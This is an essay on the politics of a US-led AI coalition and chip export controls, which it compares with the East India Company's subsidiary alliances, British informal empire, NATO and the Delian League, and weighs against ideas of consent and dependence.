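On Wertheimer's view, the Company's 1798 proposal to the Nizam was an offer, because the Company had no duty to lend him troops. Its 1801 demand to Saadat Ali was a threat, because he was paying what his treaty required and stood to lose his government if he refused to pay more.

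Suppose a country is deciding whether to join an AI coalition, and its welfare outside is 4 (the numbers are invented). Its welfare inside would be 3, from benefits worth 5 minus 2 for lost control over its suppliers and laws, so it stays out. The coalition then cuts off its supplies, which lowers its welfare outside to 1. The country now joins, because 3 is better than 1. It joins freely in the sense that nobody threatens to invade, but its welfare is 1 lower than at the start.

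If the benefits were 7 instead of 5, membership would be worth 5 after subtracting the same loss of control. The country would then join and be better off, even if it could still buy chips elsewhere.

| | Outside at first | Inside | Outside at the time of decision | Decision | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest benefits, supplies continue | 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 | Stays out | 0 |
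| Modest benefits, supplies denied | 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 | Joins | −1 |
| Large benefits, supplies continue | 4 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 4 | Joins | +1 |

The country joins in both of the last two cases, so growing membership doesn't show which one applies. This is a reason to be careful about treating consent as proof of benefit. A better test would be whether countries still joined if harmless outsiders could buy chips on ordinary commercial terms.

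Amodei's aim of making it "less and less attractive to be outside" the coalition could mean only that members get richer while outsiders stay at 4, which nobody could reasonably complain about. But he also wants the costs of remaining outside to be "clear", and cutting off supplies would push some outsiders below 4. If the coalition denied chips only to adversaries, which is one reading of his essay, most countries would never be in the second row of the table. According to IBTimes UK's *US-Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*, the State Department says Pax Silica is "not about isolating others".

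The starting number may also be wrong. If Chinese AI would have brought the country down to 2 without a coalition, membership at 3 is an improvement. Wellesley could have made the same argument for the subsidiary alliances, with the Marathas as the outside threat.

Using one set of numbers for a whole country also ignores how gains and losses are divided within it. The Philippines plans a Pax Silica industrial hub of about 16 square kilometres at New Clark City, north of Manila. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes a controversy over whether the hub will displace farming and fishing communities. The government could receive the gain of 5 while those families bear most of the loss of 2.

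### Whether anyone has a right to another country's chips

A defender of the coalition can reply that the example uses the wrong baseline. The country had 4 only because others were willing to sell it chips, and it has no right to make them sell. On Wertheimer's moral baseline it is entitled only to 1, so 3 is a real offer. Similarly, the Company had no duty to lend the Nizam soldiers.

This is a good reply when a country decides not to export its own chips. It is weaker when the coalition stops others from selling theirs. American export rules already cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, so Washington can interfere in other countries' trade by, for example, blocking a sale between a Taiwanese manufacturer and a buyer in Nairobi. The reply is also weaker if the coalition encouraged a country to run its hospitals on American AI and later threatened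 to withdraw it. It fails in an emergency, because the owner of a boat has no right to demand a drowning swimmer's house in return for a rescue. Refusing to sell AI that a country badly needed for its health or defence might be closer to that case than to an ordinary refusal to trade.

The coalition's conditions also matter. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) proposes giving China the civilian benefits of AI only if it stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. China has no right to threaten its neighbours, so it could not fairly object to that condition. But Corr also wants to use AI to defeat Chinese censorship and to bargain for democratic reforms, and he thinks the plan could work if the democracies had a monopoly on the most powerful AI. Some Chinese citizens might be grateful for both, but their government would have a much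 stronger objection to these aims than to the demand to stop its aggression, because it could claim that the coalition was using its monopoly to decide how China is run.

### What allies keep

The other main reply is that members of an AI coalition would keep their armies and their diplomacy. Members of Pax Silica do keep both, and this makes a large difference. Here is how Hyderabad's position under the treaty of 1800 compares with that of the United Arab Emirates today.

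| | Hyderabad | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Company troops under British officers, alongside a weaker army of its own | Its own armed forces; no defence pledge in the Pax Silica Declaration |
| Payment | Land, permanently | Investment in American data centres |
| Supervision | A Resident at court | Security and reporting conditions on chips |
| Diplomacy | No negotiations without first consulting the Company | Its own, with some cooperation against "countries of concern" in technology |
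| Leaving | A permanent treaty | A declaration that does not appear to be binding |

The Emirates have kept the freedom to work with rival powers, and they use it. The Carnegie Endowment article cites American concern that they are increasingly working with China on AI. Under the subsidiary alliance, by contrast, no British Resident would have allowed the Nizam of Hyderabad to rehire his French officers.

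Member states would have less freedom if their armed forces came to rely on American models, because they would then need American cooperation to fight, even with their own officers in command. They could reduce that risk by using more than one supplier or building some models of their own, and the San Francisco Declaration does mention "building trusted capabilities across the participants".

The Emirates could leave Pax Silica by sending a letter. They would keep their government, their oil and the chips they had already bought, but they would need Washington's permission, or another supplier, to replace the chips when they wore out. By contrast, Baji Rao II, the nominal head of the Maratha confederacy, signed a subsidiary treaty in 1802 and tried to end it by force in 1817. By the following summer he had lost his throne and his lands.

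## Control without annexation: informal empire and dependence on another country's AI

Baji Rao had let the Company station troops in his country, and it could use them against him. Britain influenced many other countries in the nineteenth century without stationing troops there. These countries borrowed in London, sold to British merchants and signed trade treaties, and historians still disagree about whether this gave Britain control over them. It is similarly unclear whether a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American AI would be under American control.

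### The imperialism of free trade

Until the 1950s, most historians thought that Britain lost interest in empire in the mid-nineteenth century, when free trade was most popular, and returned to conquest after about 1880. Gallagher and Robinson argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953) that these historians had counted only the colonies coloured red on the map. They compared this to judging an iceberg by the part above the water.

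Between 1841 and 1851, when its indifference to empire was supposedly at its height, Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places. Yet no more than a sixth of the credit that British investors had built up abroad by 1880, about £1.2 billion, was in the formal empire.

Gallagher and Robinson concluded that throughout the nineteenth century British governments had wanted security for British trade and for the routes to India, and had used the cheapest method that worked. They summed up the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". If a foreign government kept order and welcomed trade, Britain mostly left it alone. If a weak government did not, Britain pressured it with treaties or warships, and annexed territory as a last resort. Pressure often became unnecessary, because local merchants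 and landowners who depended on foreign trade used their influence to protect it.

In Egypt, informal control turned into British rule. Foreign loans had wrecked the country's finances by the 1870s, and Britain and France took joint control of them to protect the lenders. This provoked a nationalist revolt in 1881. Britain invaded the next year, intending to restore a friendly government and leave, but the invasion damaged the Egyptian state so badly that only British force could hold it together. "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government," wrote the prime minister, William Gladstone. The last British troops left in 1956.

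### Argentina and the Ottoman Empire

Gallagher and Robinson also discuss Argentina, which Britain never ruled. In 1824 the foreign secretary, George Canning, wrote that Spanish America was free and that "she is English" unless Britain badly mismanaged its affairs. Britain recognised the government in Buenos Aires by signing a commercial treaty with it. But Juan Manuel de Rosas, who came to power soon afterwards, would not cooperate, and the river trade into the interior suffered. British and French warships fought their way up the Paraná in 1845, but Rosas did not give in, and by 1849 Britain had accepted Argentina's authority over the river.

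An Argentine rival overthrew Rosas in 1852 with Brazilian help, and the new government opened the rivers. Gallagher and Robinson think the attraction of British trade did more to remove him than British intervention. British loans and railways followed, and in the 1880s Argentina's exports doubled while its foreign debt grew sevenfold. When Argentina defaulted at the start of the 1890s, bankers urged the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to intervene, but he refused.

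The Ottoman government had less room to refuse. In 1838 the sultan needed help against Muhammad Ali, his rebellious governor in Egypt, and signed a treaty that abolished state trading monopolies and limited the duty on British imports to 5%. After the empire defaulted in 1875, its European creditors set up an office in Istanbul that collected several Ottoman taxes, including those on salt and spirits, and used them to repay the debt. The government could not raise its tariff from 8% to 11% until the European powers agreed in 1907. Yet in 1914 it cancelled the foreigners' treaty privileges and entered the war against Britain.

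### When influence becomes control

The historian D. C. M. Platt replied to Gallagher and Robinson in 1968, arguing that mid-Victorian governments had a narrow idea of their job. They wanted British merchants to compete on the same terms as other foreigners, and they generally refused to collect private debts or seek special privileges. Trading heavily with a country, or being able to influence it, is not the same as controlling it. Attard writes in *Informal Empire* that the term has been contentious since 1953, because the underlying dispute was whether historians would accept a new concept of empire.

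In *Empires* (1986), Michael Doyle defines empire as the effective control, formal or informal, of one society by another. If a state controls only its allies' foreign policy, Doyle calls this hegemony. He reserves "empire" for control that also extends to their internal affairs.

Platt's objection and Doyle's definition together suggest asking whether the stronger party can determine the weaker state's important decisions, such as its taxes, its alliances and who governs it, and whether it does. If it can and does, the relationship is an informal empire. If it can but doesn't, the weaker state depends on the stronger party's restraint, which republican philosophers think is bad in itself. If it can't, the two countries are just trading, however unequally.

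The best evidence of informal control comes from cases where the two governments disagreed. Argentina and Britain both wanted Argentine beef to reach London, so that trade doesn't show which of them was deciding. When they disagreed over the Paraná, Britain used force and still failed, and Argentina set its own tariffs throughout. Platt therefore has the stronger case on Argentina, but not on Ottoman tariffs, which the government in Istanbul wanted to raise for years and could not. The European powers shared that control, though, and it did not extend to the Ottoman decision to go to war. Because a country can be under informal control on some subjects and not others, we have to examine each subject separately.

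### What a supplier can withdraw

An AI supplier can influence a government by threatening to cut off its access. The pressure depends on how much the country would lose each day without the service, how long it would need to find a replacement, and how much the replacement would cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access to a model would cost a country $10 million a day, that replacing it would take 200 days, and that switching would cost another $500 million. A cutoff would then cost the country $2.5 billion, so its government has a reason to accept any demand from the supplier that would cost less. If the country had a tested backup that it could bring into use in ten days for $100 million, a cutoff would cost it only $200 million. The supplier must also be willing to carry out the threat, even though it would lose a customer and frighten the others.

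These quantities differ a lot between layers of the AI stack. The times in this table are rough judgements about a typical customer.

| Layer | Who can withdraw it | How soon it hurts | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, through export licences; in principle also the governments of other countries in the supply chain | Over years, since installed chips keep working but the country cannot expand | Very difficult at scale, because Huawei makes so few |
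| Cloud service | The company that runs it, or that company's home government | Hours or days | Months or more, to move data, adapt software and find spare capacity |
| Model access | The developer or its home government | Minutes | Days for a simple chatbot; much longer for a weapon or a hospital system built and tested around one model |
| Updates | The developer or its home government | Months, as the model falls behind and security flaws remain | Another developer's model, or skilled local engineers |

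Cloud service is probably the layer where a government would feel a threat soonest. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within days the sanctions led Microsoft, an American company, to suspend Nayara's email and other services. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, and the Indian government had no part in the suspension. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

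A ban on new chips works more like the Ottoman tariff treaty. It would not cause an emergency, but it could limit a country's options for decades.

### Who hosts the compute, and who owns it

Having data centres at home may not protect a country from having its access to AI cut off. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, separates three things that governments often treat as one: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. It covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market, and records which AI chips customers can rent in each region where those providers have data centres.

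The New York Times reported the results in June 2025 in *The Global A.I. Divide*. Only 32 countries had AI data centres of this kind. American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, so American and Chinese companies together ran about 95%. Most of the chips were Nvidia's.

The study leaves out private clusters and government machines, and its count of hubs gives little information about their size. But it explains why a country can do well on one measure and badly on the others. If Microsoft owns a data centre near Paris and fills it with Nvidia chips, French police can enter it, but the US government could order Microsoft to stop serving a customer there and could refuse to license new chips for it.

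*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the present situation with the struggle of oil-producing countries to control their own oil. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, it gained the wells and the world's largest refinery, but it lacked tankers and many of the technicians it needed. Britain then organised a boycott that drove away nearly all the buyers, and Iran's oil exports almost stopped. A government that seized an American data centre might similarly have working chips but nobody to supply the software, spare parts or newer chips.

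### Washington's rule on rented chips

In November 2026 the United States restricted what other countries may do with chips they already have. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the export controls by renting chips in third countries.

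The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, most of which are under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule can also apply after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre in Malaysia must get permission from Washington if it starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company on that scale.

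The United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. So Amazon may be able to fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor there needs one.

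Singapore is on this list even though it signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the San Francisco Declaration.

The rule partly passes the test for control. The United States is deciding who may rent computers in Malaysia, and it can enforce the decision by refusing future chips to a data centre that disobeys. It has also said that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion. But the control is narrow, since Malaysia can still trade with China in everything else and chooses its own government and allies. The United States can also argue that it is only attaching a condition to its own technology, like a landlord who forbids subletting.

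The US government's legal authority to restrict remote access to AI chips is less secure than its practical power to do so. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to give it this authority. A court might decide that the bureau cannot impose the restrictions without that bill.

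### Exporting the whole stack

Washington restricts some sales but helps American companies make others. The American AI Exports Program, recently renamed the American SI Exports Program (for "super intelligence"), carries out an executive order by President Trump on exporting the American AI stack. Groups of companies assemble packages that a foreign government could buy whole. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* describes the terms. Each package must contain hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Foreign companies may take part unless they are in China or under Chinese control. Proposals are stronger if they aim at a country that might otherwise buy from China.

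Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups. American commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The sellers get faster export reviews and help finding federal finance, but not a contract. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies among the 33 groups, with several companies leading more than one group.

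So far, the program has produced a catalogue. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that it will merely approve deals companies would have made anyway, and want the government to use it as a tool of statecraft. If they are right about its present form, the program adds little to American control, because countries would have bought the same chips without it.

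A program that did change what countries bought could add a good deal to their dependence. A government that buys all five layers from one group and later leaves has to replace them all, or at least check that the layers it keeps work with the new ones. Buyers can reduce this risk because 33 groups are competing for their business and, from 30 November, companies can also apply for support for a single deal that includes only the layers the customer wants. But every seller in the program is subject to the same export law, so choosing among them gives no protection against a decision by the US government.

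Anthropic argues in support of such exports that "locking in trusted American infrastructure" would deny Chinese companies the footholds they need to compete abroad. The purpose is to keep Huawei out, not to give orders to the buyers. But lock-in makes leaving expensive, which deters a customer who objects to an American demand as well as one who is tempted by Huawei. Anthropic accepts this reasoning when the supplier is Chinese, since it warns that Chinese data centres abroad would give Beijing "significant influence". It could reply that Washington is less likely to abuse such influence. That may well be true, but the United States would still have it.

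Amodei's objection to treating AI as ordinary trade makes this problem look more serious. He thinks people treat it that way because of their experience with the internet and telecommunications, which made countries richer without determining which were powerful. If he is right that AI will be the main source of military power, a country that buys its whole AI stack from abroad is taking a much bigger risk than Argentina took when it let British companies build its railways.

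Amodei's own policy would not remove the risk, because coalition members without their own chips would depend on the same few suppliers. But it would make the conditions explicit. A buyer in the export program accepts few political terms at first and may face new ones later, when leaving has become expensive. A country joining Amodei's coalition would know from the start that it had to restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons at home. Those terms interfere more with domestic law, but a parliament could read and vote on them before the country became dependent.

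### What limits a supplier's control

The Netherlands and Taiwan can reasonably say that the United States depends on ASML and TSMC, which Anthropic credits with helping to build the democracies' lead in AI. If Washington threatened the Netherlands, the Dutch could threaten to stop servicing ASML's chipmaking machines.

The threat would be hard to carry out, because ASML would lose its biggest customers and Taiwan relies on American help against a Chinese attack. American pressure has also worked on the Dutch before. From 2018 Washington urged them to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and they have never allowed one to go there. The Dutch government had security worries of its own, so this may have been persuasion rather than control. In any case, mutual dependence protects only countries that make something the Americans need, and Kenya and Peru have no equivalent of ASML.

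Open-weight models are more useful to them. Once a country has downloaded one, nobody can take it back, and it will run on the chips the country already has. A ministry that kept one installed and tested could survive the loss of an American model with some inconvenience, like the country with the ten-day backup. But an open-weight model does not replace a cloud service for a country without its own data centre, and it goes out of date unless someone keeps releasing new ones. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories, which have often released their models this way, are starting to keep their best ones to themselves. It also objects that users can remove the safeguards, so the spread of these models may reduce American control but also increase the danger from terrorists.

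Rival suppliers limit a supplier's control by making it easier to replace. Gallagher and Robinson noticed something similar in Latin America, where Britain found it harder to intervene once the United States was strong enough to keep European powers out. A government that can buy from Huawei can better resist an American threat, even if it never buys anything.

This reply is awkward for the coalition's supporters, because in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, nearly every country outside a few autocracies would have lost the Chinese alternative that limited American control. The coalition could make up for this by encouraging strong suppliers in several member countries, so that a buyer in a dispute with the United States could switch to a South Korean or French supplier. That would help only if those suppliers did not need American chips or permission.

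Almost no country can be fully independent in AI. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", which means identifying where a country depends on others at each layer, using several suppliers, and insisting on technical standards that let it switch between them. In the earlier example, this would reduce the number of days a country needs to recover. Companies also sell products that promise sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can give customers more control over their data and computing, but often change the form of a country's dependence. For example, a French company running Microsoft's software in a French building has more control over who reads its files, but still needs Microsoft for new versions.

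Many governments will decide that the benefits of foreign AI are worth the dependence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty over it. If a country waited ten years to build its own medical AI so that it could stay independent, some of its people would die in the meantime of diseases that a foreign system could have detected.

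Argentina also gained from depending on foreigners. By 1913 it was one of the world's richer countries, with a railway network that British investors had largely paid for. When it bought the British-owned lines in 1948, the trains kept running because the track, the stations and most of the staff were already in Argentina. A country that rents its AI from a data centre in Virginia could not take over the service in this way, because the equipment and the staff who run it are abroad.

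## Consent as a defence: empire by invitation

Many governments want American AI, much as Argentina's governments wanted British railways and borrowed in London to get them. The coalition's defenders can call this demand a basic difference from empire, since the people of Bengal never asked the East India Company to rule them. If countries ask the United States to lead, and could just as easily refuse, it isn't obvious that the arrangement wrongs anyone.

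### What Western Europe asked for

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad (1986) argued in *Empire by Invitation?* that American predominance in Western Europe began more or less by invitation between 1945 and 1952, because Western Europeans often asked the Americans to come. He still thought American power grew more strikingly than Soviet power after the war, since the United States had influence in most of the world while the Soviet Union had little outside its own borderlands.

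The Europeans first asked the United States for money. Britain negotiated a loan of $3.75 billion in December 1945. In June 1947 George Marshall, the American secretary of state, offered help to all of Europe but said the initiative had to come from the Europeans. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, and his officials took this to mean "It is up to us to tell them what we want", according to New Statesman (2022). Bevin agreed to invite the Soviet Union to a conference in Paris to placate the French left, but first got his French counterpart, Georges Bidault, to promise that France would go ahead whatever Moscow did.

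Sixteen countries then drew up a joint list of their needs, which at first came to about $28 billion. American officials thought Congress would never pay that much, so the countries cut it to $22 billion. President Truman asked Congress for $17 billion. The United States provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, of which Britain got roughly $3.2 billion and France $2.7 billion.

The Europeans also wanted more military protection than the Americans were ready to give. In March 1948 Bidault wrote to Marshall asking for closer military cooperation, and Bevin proposed an Atlantic security pact. Britain, France and the Benelux countries signed a defence treaty that month, partly to convince Congress that they would contribute to their own defence. The Europeans hoped the North Atlantic Treaty would automatically commit the United States to fight. In the version that twelve countries signed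 in April 1949, each member promised only to take "such action as it deems necessary".

Washington put pressure on Western European countries. Before the Italian election of April 1948, Marshall warned that aid would stop if the Communists won, and the CIA secretly paid their opponents. West Germany received aid while Allied armies still occupied it, so it was hardly free to turn the Americans away. But the Europeans could also resist. The American Interest (2018) argues that the United States treated Western Europe as a full partner in carrying out the Marshall Plan, and cites the historian Charles Maier's finding that American leaders repeatedly put off demands for austerity, even when French and Italian taxpayers were evading their taxes. Dobson and Marsh question whether "empire" is the right word, since after 1950 the Americans could not topple inconvenient European leaders or turn these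 countries into client states.

Sweden offers some of the best evidence that the invitations were genuine. It accepted Marshall aid but stayed neutral and out of NATO, so a country could get much of the benefit without joining the alliance. Aid was never entirely separate from American strategy, because the Battle Act of 1951 required the government to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. But the conditions were looser than those Amodei proposed in 2024, which tied the benefits of AI to support for the coalition's political strategy.

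### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

Inviting in a much stronger country is dangerous because it may later abuse its position or lose interest and leave. G. John Ikenberry (2000), who later helped propose the Concert of Democracies, asks in *After Victory* why weaker states took that risk after 1945, and why the United States accepted limits on its power when it was at its strongest.

A state that has just won a major war can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept. The last option works only if the other states stop fearing domination and abandonment. Ikenberry thinks the leading state can reassure them by binding itself with alliances, courts, joint commands and rules that are hard to break. These institutions "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution limits what a party can do after it wins an election.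 In exchange, the weaker states accept an order that suits the leader and may outlast its dominance.

By binding itself, the leader gives up gains now for gains later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it could extract 10 a year by dominating others while its lead lasts and 2 a year afterwards, or gain 6 a year throughout by binding itself. Over twenty years, restraint would bring in 120. Domination would bring in 80 if the lead lasts five years, 120 if it lasts ten, and 200 if it lasts all twenty.

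This is a problem for the AI coalition because Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect powerful AI to give its owner an enormous advantage. If American leaders thought this advantage would be brief, they would have good reason to accept limits on their power while other countries still wanted a deal, but that reason would mostly disappear if they thought the advantage would be permanent. Ikenberry expects a larger gap in power to make such limits easier to agree on, since the leader can make more concessions and weaker states need them more. But he assumes that the leader will want partners later.

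Ikenberry's *Power and liberal order* (2005) describes two bargains between the United States and its partners. In one, the United States offered protection, markets and technology in return for diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In the other, its partners accepted American leadership, and the United States followed agreed rules and gave them "voice opportunities", or regular chances to influence its decisions. He concludes that "this is not empire". He is less confident about East Asia, where the United States made separate security agreements with each ally. He thinks a system built mainly on such bilateral ties and client states would follow a neo-imperial logic. The Gulf chip agreement looks more like this bilateral model than the rule-based one, though Pax Silica has some features of both.

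Realists object that institutions bind a superpower only when it is willing to be bound. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, breaking a central promise of the post-war monetary system without consulting his allies. Ikenberry accepts that the United States tried to lock other countries in while leaving itself as free as possible. He argues that its institutions still left it more restrained than it would have been without them, and NATO's practice of deciding by consensus supports him. An AI coalition would place no comparable restraint on the United States if Washington went on issuing every export licence alone.

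### Order in exchange for compliance

David Lake, another American political scientist, disputes the usual assumption that sovereign states are never under anyone's authority. *Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) notes that we normally think of authority as coming from an existing law. Arnold Schwarzenegger, for example, went from actor to governor of California because he won a lawful election. No such law exists above states, but Lake argues that authority can also grow out of an exchange, in which a dominant state provides order that other states value and they come to accept its right to give them certain commands.

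Lake measures hierarchy by how many of the weaker state's actions the stronger state may regulate. A state might accept its protector's authority to forbid other alliances, but not to call it into a war. If it later accepts that authority too, the hierarchy has grown. Empire is near the far end of the scale, where the dominant state regulates most of what the weaker one does. In Lake's account, a modern alliance differs from a colony mainly in how much sovereignty the weaker state has handed over.

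The main finding of *Escape from the State of Nature* (Lake 2007) is that subordinate states spend a significantly smaller share of their economies on defence than states outside such relationships. Lake also finds that they trade more and that their protector is more likely to help them in a crisis. In return, among other things, they follow it into wars, as nearly all the Latin American countries followed the United States into both world wars, often without sending troops.

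On this account, Amodei's promise that coalition members would keep "full authority" over their own affairs is less reassuring. A country can keep its government, courts and flag while accepting commands about its chips, weapons and export customers. Amodei's six goals already cover many of these matters, though a member might willingly agree to all six.

A weakness of Lake's theory is that a state may comply out of fear, which can look just like acceptance from outside. Even real acceptance can be hard to reverse. A country that spends less on its army because it trusts its protector will need that protector more ten years later.

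### When consent is good enough

Most people think a signature does not justify an agreement if the signer signed at gunpoint, misunderstood the terms, or signed for someone who had not authorised him. Four conditions on agreements between states follow from this, and a long-term agreement must meet the last one repeatedly.

1. The state had a tolerable alternative. Sweden could prosper outside NATO. An alternative that the stronger party has deliberately made worse, as in the earlier example of denied supplies, doesn't count.
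2. It had adequate information. Britain accepted the loan of 1945 on condition that holders of pounds could soon exchange them for dollars. When this began in July 1947, so many did so that Britain suspended the arrangement after five weeks. Neither government had foreseen how bad the run would be. AI agreements will be harder to judge, because nobody knows what the models will be able to do in five years.
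3. Its government was entitled to speak for the people it bound. In 1949 the North Atlantic Treaty covered "the Algerian Departments of France", although most Algerians had no equal vote in choosing the French government that signed it.
4. It could leave at an affordable price. David Hume made this point in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) against the theory that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the ocean.

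These conditions can be met to different degrees. Western Europe in 1947 was desperately short of dollars, but its people could still vote against the governments that took the money. Consent given under pressure of circumstances can still be valid, as when a patient with gangrene agrees to an amputation. But that consent covers only the operation and gives the surgeon no lasting authority over the patient's other affairs.

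### France leaves, Naxos tries to

On 7 March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle wrote to President Johnson that France would withdraw its forces from NATO's integrated military command, which put allied troops under one American supreme commander. He also wanted foreign troops and headquarters off French soil by April 1967. The United States had to move tens of thousands of people and large stocks of supplies, and NATO moved its military headquarters to Belgium.

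Johnson was angry but told his defence secretary that when a man asks you to leave his house, you get your hat and go. France stayed in the alliance, and its generals soon agreed with NATO's on how their forces would cooperate in a war. France returned to the command structure in 2009.

France could risk this because it had its own army and, since 1960, its own nuclear weapons, and because West Germany and the allied troops there stood between it and the Soviet Union. Britain was the only other European ally with its own nuclear weapons, so France's accepted exit does not prove that all the allies were equally free to leave. West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons and a Soviet army on its border, could hardly have done the same.

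France could supply its own defence except for computers. In the mid-1960s, before de Gaulle's letter, the United States withheld supercomputers that the French atomic energy commission wanted, because they would have helped it design a hydrogen bomb. France responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build up a French computer industry that never caught up with IBM. Even then, the United States could put pressure on France by withholding advanced computers, but France's existing army and weapons kept working without them.

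The Delian League was founded in 478 BC and, like NATO, began with an invitation. Greek cities around the Aegean wanted protection from Persia and disliked the Spartan commander leading them, so they asked Athens to take over. Members supplied either ships or money. According to the historian Thucydides, Athenian envoys were still using this defence in 432 BC, when they told the Spartans that the allies had come and asked Athens to lead, and that it had not taken its empire by force.

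In about 470 BC the island of Naxos tried to leave the Delian League. Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides calls Naxos the first allied city to lose its freedom against the league's established rule, and others followed. Thasos revolted a few years later after a quarrel with Athens over Thasian mines and trading posts. It held out into a third year, and then had to demolish its walls, surrender its fleet and pay Athens money. In 454 the league's treasury moved from Delos to Athens.

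Athens could argue that Naxos had no right to leave. The allies had sworn to stay together, and had sunk lumps of iron in the sea to show that the oath would last until the iron floated. Persia was still dangerous, and Naxos would still have been protected by the other cities' ships patrolling the Aegean. But if that justified the siege, the allies' original invitation to Athens could justify almost anything Athens later did to them.

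Thucydides partly blames the allies for what happened to them. Most grew tired of military service and chose to pay Athens instead of supplying ships. Athens used the money to enlarge its own fleet, while the allies that paid were unprepared and inexperienced when they revolted. Each city's choice was free and reasonable at the time, but together these choices made leaving impossible. Lake's finding about defence spending suggests that the same temptation exists today. A member that bought all its AI defences from the coalition's leader would be in the same position as the allies that paid Athens.

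### A ruler who joins for his own security

Suppose an autocratic government joins an AI coalition because it fears its neighbours. It has competent advisers, could buy Chinese systems instead, and has negotiated a good exit clause. Its consent easily meets three of the conditions, but nobody elected the government, and it may also be joining to gain security against its own people.

Under international law, whoever effectively controls a country can usually sign agreements for it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge criticised this practice in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) because it lets a dictator sell the country's oil or borrow in its name, which helps him stay in power and makes coups more attractive. A recognised right to obtain powerful AI on a country's behalf could be an even stronger incentive to seize power.

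Lake describes the weaker party to the exchange as the citizens who make up the subordinate state. On that account, a bargain that protects a ruler but gives his subjects nothing would hardly create authority over them, even if the ruler obeyed every command.

This does not mean the coalition should refuse to deal with the ruler. His subjects might badly need its medicines, and they have not agreed to go without them. They would probably have more reason to want the coalition's ban on AI-powered repression than any other term, even though he would dislike it most. His signature therefore matters less when a term protects his subjects than when it places a burden on them, such as hosting foreign drones. The same reasoning also applies, though less strongly, to democracies whose officials sign AI declarations without a vote in parliament.

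### What people and governments want now

The best available survey measures trust in different powers to regulate AI, which is related to leadership but not the same thing. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

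These figures partly support the case for the coalition, since the United States does better than China. But 37% is weak evidence of an invitation. People who preferred American rules to Chinese ones might still prefer European rules, or their own, to both.

Views of the United States in general are more favourable, but changeable. In *The Status Quo Coalition*, the military historian Bret Devereaux discusses a 2023 Pew survey of about 27,000 people in 23 countries. In the median country, 82% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, but 61% said that it contributes to peace and stability, and 59% had a favourable opinion of it. By spring 2025, in a slightly different set of 24 countries, the favourable share had fallen to 49%. A country that signs a twenty-year agreement when its people like the American president may still be bound by it after that approval has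 gone.

Devereaux thinks governments' behaviour is stronger evidence than polls. Through most of history, weaker states joined together against whichever power was strongest. Since the Cold War they mostly haven't, although China and the European Union are both large enough to anchor an opposing group. He argues this is because industrial countries can get rich faster by investing than by conquest, so they have little to gain from upsetting a stable order, and many would rather let the Americans and their friends run it.

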